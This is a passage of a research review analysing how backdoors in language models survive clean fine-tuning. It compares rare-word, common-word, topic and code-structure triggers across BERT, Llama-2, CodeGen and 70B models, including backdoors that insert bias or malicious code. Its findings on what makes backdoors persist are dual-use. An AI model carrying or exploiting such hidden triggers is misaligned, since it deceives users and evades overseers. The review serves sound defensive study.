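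The last stage of training can change the result of a comparison, since the hostile phrase came back when the team trained the pirate style away. One follow-up, *how to reduce capability degradation from off model sft*, uses the same 15 backdoors in a Qwen model and adds a short final stage of training on the model's own answers. Measuring the attack success rate before and after such a stage would show whether it brings any backdoors back.

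To see how often a backdoor returns within a single run, the team took checkpoints from several points in the backdoor training of the 70-billion-parameter models and trained them on helpful answers. ASR fell and then recovered in multiple runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return. High learning rates were not the only cause, and the backdoor returned much less often with pirate answers. Models with more backdoor training were generally more robust.

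### Which trigger words a model forgets

Triggers of the same type can also differ. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in BERT before it had learned any task. Each trigger moved BERT's summary representation of a text to a fixed vector the attacker chose. If a user later trained a classifier on top of BERT, the trigger would force one of the labels, although the attacker could not know in advance which one.

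Shen and colleagues counted how many times they had to insert a trigger into a text before the predicted label changed, instead of measuring ASR. A higher number means a weaker backdoor. They put nine triggers, including "serendipity", "Don Quixote", "uw" and two emoticons, into one model and fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews.

Training on small datasets left most of the triggers intact. After training on 128,000 reviews, the model had largely forgotten "serendipity" and one of the emoticons, but other triggers still worked. After 512,000, the attack no longer worked. The ranking of the triggers also changed as the dataset grew. "Don Quixote" needed nearly twice as many insertions as the emoticon after training on 8,000 reviews, but far fewer after training on 16,000. Shen and colleagues suggest that different samples of reviews pushed the weights in different directions.

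Repeating the same reviews had less effect than adding new ones. Over 25 passes through the data, most triggers weakened at first and then levelled off. The linear theory predicts this, because errors on familiar reviews shrink while new reviews continue to produce errors.

#### Common words as triggers

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a trigger fades faster when it is common in the clean data. They used nine words that appeared between 128 and 40,124 times in 8,000 reviews. The most common word, "the", needed 1.72 insertions, while the rarest, "useful", needed 3.46. They concluded that frequency may not matter.

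That conclusion depends on how they counted. An average review already contained about five instances of "the", and the researchers counted only the additional ones. They also found that the model ignored "the" until a text contained enough of it. Adding the average number already present changes the picture:

| Trigger word | Average number already in a review | Insertions needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
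| the | 5.0 | 1.72 | 6.7 |
| of | 2.0 | 2.81 | 4.8 |
| that | 1.0 | 4.29 | 5.3 |
| one | 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.6 |
| had | 0.3 | 2.52 | 2.8 |
| way | 0.1 | 2.52 | 2.6 |
| going | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.8 |
| already | 0.03 | 3.16 | 3.2 |
| useful | 0.02 | 3.46 | 3.5 |

The four most common words now have the highest totals. This is closer to what the overlap hypothesis predicts but doesn't confirm it, because the model may have learned a higher threshold for common words during backdoor training, when clean text already contained many of them. Shen and colleagues report only the counts from after clean training, so we can't tell how much of each total is due to forgetting.

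#### Words that matter to the task

A second set of nine words gives better support for the hypothesis. The clean task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, and six of the words were relevant to it:

| Trigger word | Connection to the task | Occurrences in the reviews | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | Positive | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| love | Positive | 1,303 | 4.75 |
| best | Positive | 1,215 | 3.20 |
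| bad | Negative | 931 | 14.8 |
| waste | Negative | 536 | 4.32 |
| disappointed | Negative | 492 | 2.58 |
| one | None | 3,969 | 4.28 |
| can | None | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| have | None | 1,483 | 3.07 |

Task-related words needed 6.3 insertions on average, compared with 3.2 for neutral words. Among both positive and negative words, the more common ones were weaker triggers. But "bad" was much weaker than "one", even though "one" appeared about four times as often. How often a feature is active on clean data therefore seems to matter less than whether it is active when the model has something to learn about it. Training on reviews should change how a model processes "bad" more than how it processes "one".

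The evidence comes from one model with nine triggers, and "great" and "bad" account for most of the difference. Each trigger also had its own target vector, and in a separate test, the choice of vector affected the number of insertions more than the choice of trigger did. Still, the word "one" appeared in both sets and gave similar results (4.13 and 4.28), so the measurements are probably not just noise.

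### Topics as triggers

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) used triggers that are semantic in the usual sense. Their backdoors made Llama-2-7B-chat give biased answers whenever a prompt concerned abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. They compared these with backdoors triggered by particular words, such as "truck" and "honestly". Most of those words are common, so this is not a comparison with rare tokens. The prompts with trigger words were about the same three topics.

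Das and colleagues tested two defences, CleanGen and CROW, but not ordinary clean fine-tuning. CleanGen replaces suspicious words as the model generates text, so it cannot show what the model forgets. CROW is more relevant because it fine-tunes the model, but it does so specifically to make activations change more consistently from layer to layer, which may affect backdoors in ways that clean training would not.

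The table shows how negative the answers were before and after CROW, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model assigned the scores, which are averaged over the three topics and four proportions of poisoned data. The original Llama model scored 0.13.

| Trigger | How the researchers inserted the backdoor | Before CROW | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several words together | Composite attack | 0.21 | 0.15 |
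| Words with altered internal representations | EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Topic | Training on negative answers from GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Topic | Training on Llama's own negative answers | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Topic | Training Llama to prefer its negative answers | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Results for the same three topics ranged from no reduction to complete removal, depending on how the backdoor was inserted. These differences between insertion methods were the largest, and the averages do not support a simple ranking of topics and trigger words.

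The clearest case is the Joe Biden backdoor in two models trained only on poisoned examples. Both started with a score of 0.44. After CROW, the model trained on GPT-4's answers scored 0.49, and the model trained on Llama's own answers scored 0.13. Neither the topic nor the starting score can explain this difference. But CROW also lowered MMLU accuracy more in the model trained on Llama's answers, from 42% to 30%, than in the other model, from 46% to 42%. The backdoor may have weakened in the model trained on Llama's answers simply because CROW changed that model more.

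### Triggers spread over the whole input

There is very little evidence on distributional triggers. None of these experiments applies the same clean training to a rare-token backdoor and to one triggered by a writing style, an emotion or a language. The closest is a 2026 experiment on code, which measured how specific the triggers were but did not fine-tune the backdoored models on clean data.

The researchers used LoRA to backdoor CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter model that writes Python. Some triggers were fixed comments, such as "# audit: security-reviewed". The researchers called them semantic, but an exact comment that programmers rarely write is closer to a rare-token trigger. Other triggers changed the structure of the code without changing what it did, for example by renaming a variable or writing 2 as (1+1).

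With 5% of the training data poisoned, comment triggers had an average ASR of 91%, compared with 31% for structural triggers. The comment backdoors fired on 2% of clean prompts and the structural ones on 17.5%. Most models trained with a single structural trigger also responded to structural changes they had not been trained on. One model trained to respond to an assertion that did nothing produced malicious code on 63% of prompts with that trigger and on 47% to 55% of prompts with the other structural changes. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to detect unusual-looking code in general, which would make the learned trigger distributional.

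These false alarms are indirect evidence of greater overlap, because whatever sets off a structural backdoor must also be present in many clean programs. Clean training should weaken such a backdoor quickly, because every false alarm on a clean example would produce a large error that training would correct. The researchers did find that structural backdoors were easier to remove by undoing parts of the LoRA update. Undoing five of its 80 parts stopped all the structural triggers, while the comment triggers required ten. But the structural backdoors were much weaker to begin with, and undoing an update is different from training on clean data.

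The experiment also tested whether models responded to the meaning of the comment triggers or only to their exact wording. Models trained only on the exact comments responded to paraphrases in ordinary English 14.5% to 22% of the time. In models trained on several comments at once, the average response rate to paraphrases rose from 7.7% with 1% poisoned data to 33.5% with 20%. The number of poisoned examples can therefore affect how much a model responds to a comment's meaning rather than its exact wording, and the comment's overlap with clean data may change accordingly.

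### Other influences on survival

Comparisons of trigger types can mislead if the backdoors differ in strength. Shen and colleagues trained the same nine triggers into separate models, inserting each trigger between one and nine times per poisoned text. After identical clean training, the average number of insertions needed to change a label was 1.23 in the model trained with one insertion and 10.09 in the model trained with nine. This difference, which arose with the same triggers and clean data, is larger than the one between task-related and neutral words.

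The backdoor's behaviour may also affect how well it survives. Among the 15 Llama backdoors, hostile or otherwise bad behaviours seemed slightly more robust than friendly ones, though the replication team had too few examples to be confident. Comparing a hostile rare-token backdoor with a friendly semantic one could therefore mistake an effect of the behaviour for an effect of the trigger. A behaviour the model already produces in other contexts may also last longer than one it learned only from the backdoor data.

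Insertion methods can differ in their mix of training examples as well as in the choice between LoRA and full-weight training. The team also studied models that misbehaved by default and behaved normally only when the prompt contained a password. The bad behaviour was harder to remove when fewer training examples contained the password. The team's best guess is that many examples with the password keep normal behaviour prominent in the model, which makes that behaviour easier to recover. If this carries over to ordinary backdoors, the ratio of clean to triggered training examples could affect whether a backdoor survives, even when the trigger stays the same.

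The learning rate of the clean training can greatly affect how quickly a backdoor is forgotten. At a learning rate of 0.0003, training on pirate answers removed the hostile phrase from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the team thought it might never happen in some models. An experiment that stopped after 100 steps could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same backdoor at these two rates.

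The choice of clean data can change which of two triggers lasts longer. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one backdoored model separately on Amazon reviews and on Twitter posts. After the reviews, the meaningless strings "ks" and "oqc" needed similar numbers of insertions, 3.17 and 3.09. After the Twitter posts, "ks" needed 4.26 and "oqc" only 1.00. Fewer insertions should usually be enough in the shorter Twitter posts, but "ks" needed more. Both strings would count as rare-token triggers, so researchers who test only one string of each type on one clean dataset could easily mistake a difference between two strings for a difference between two types.
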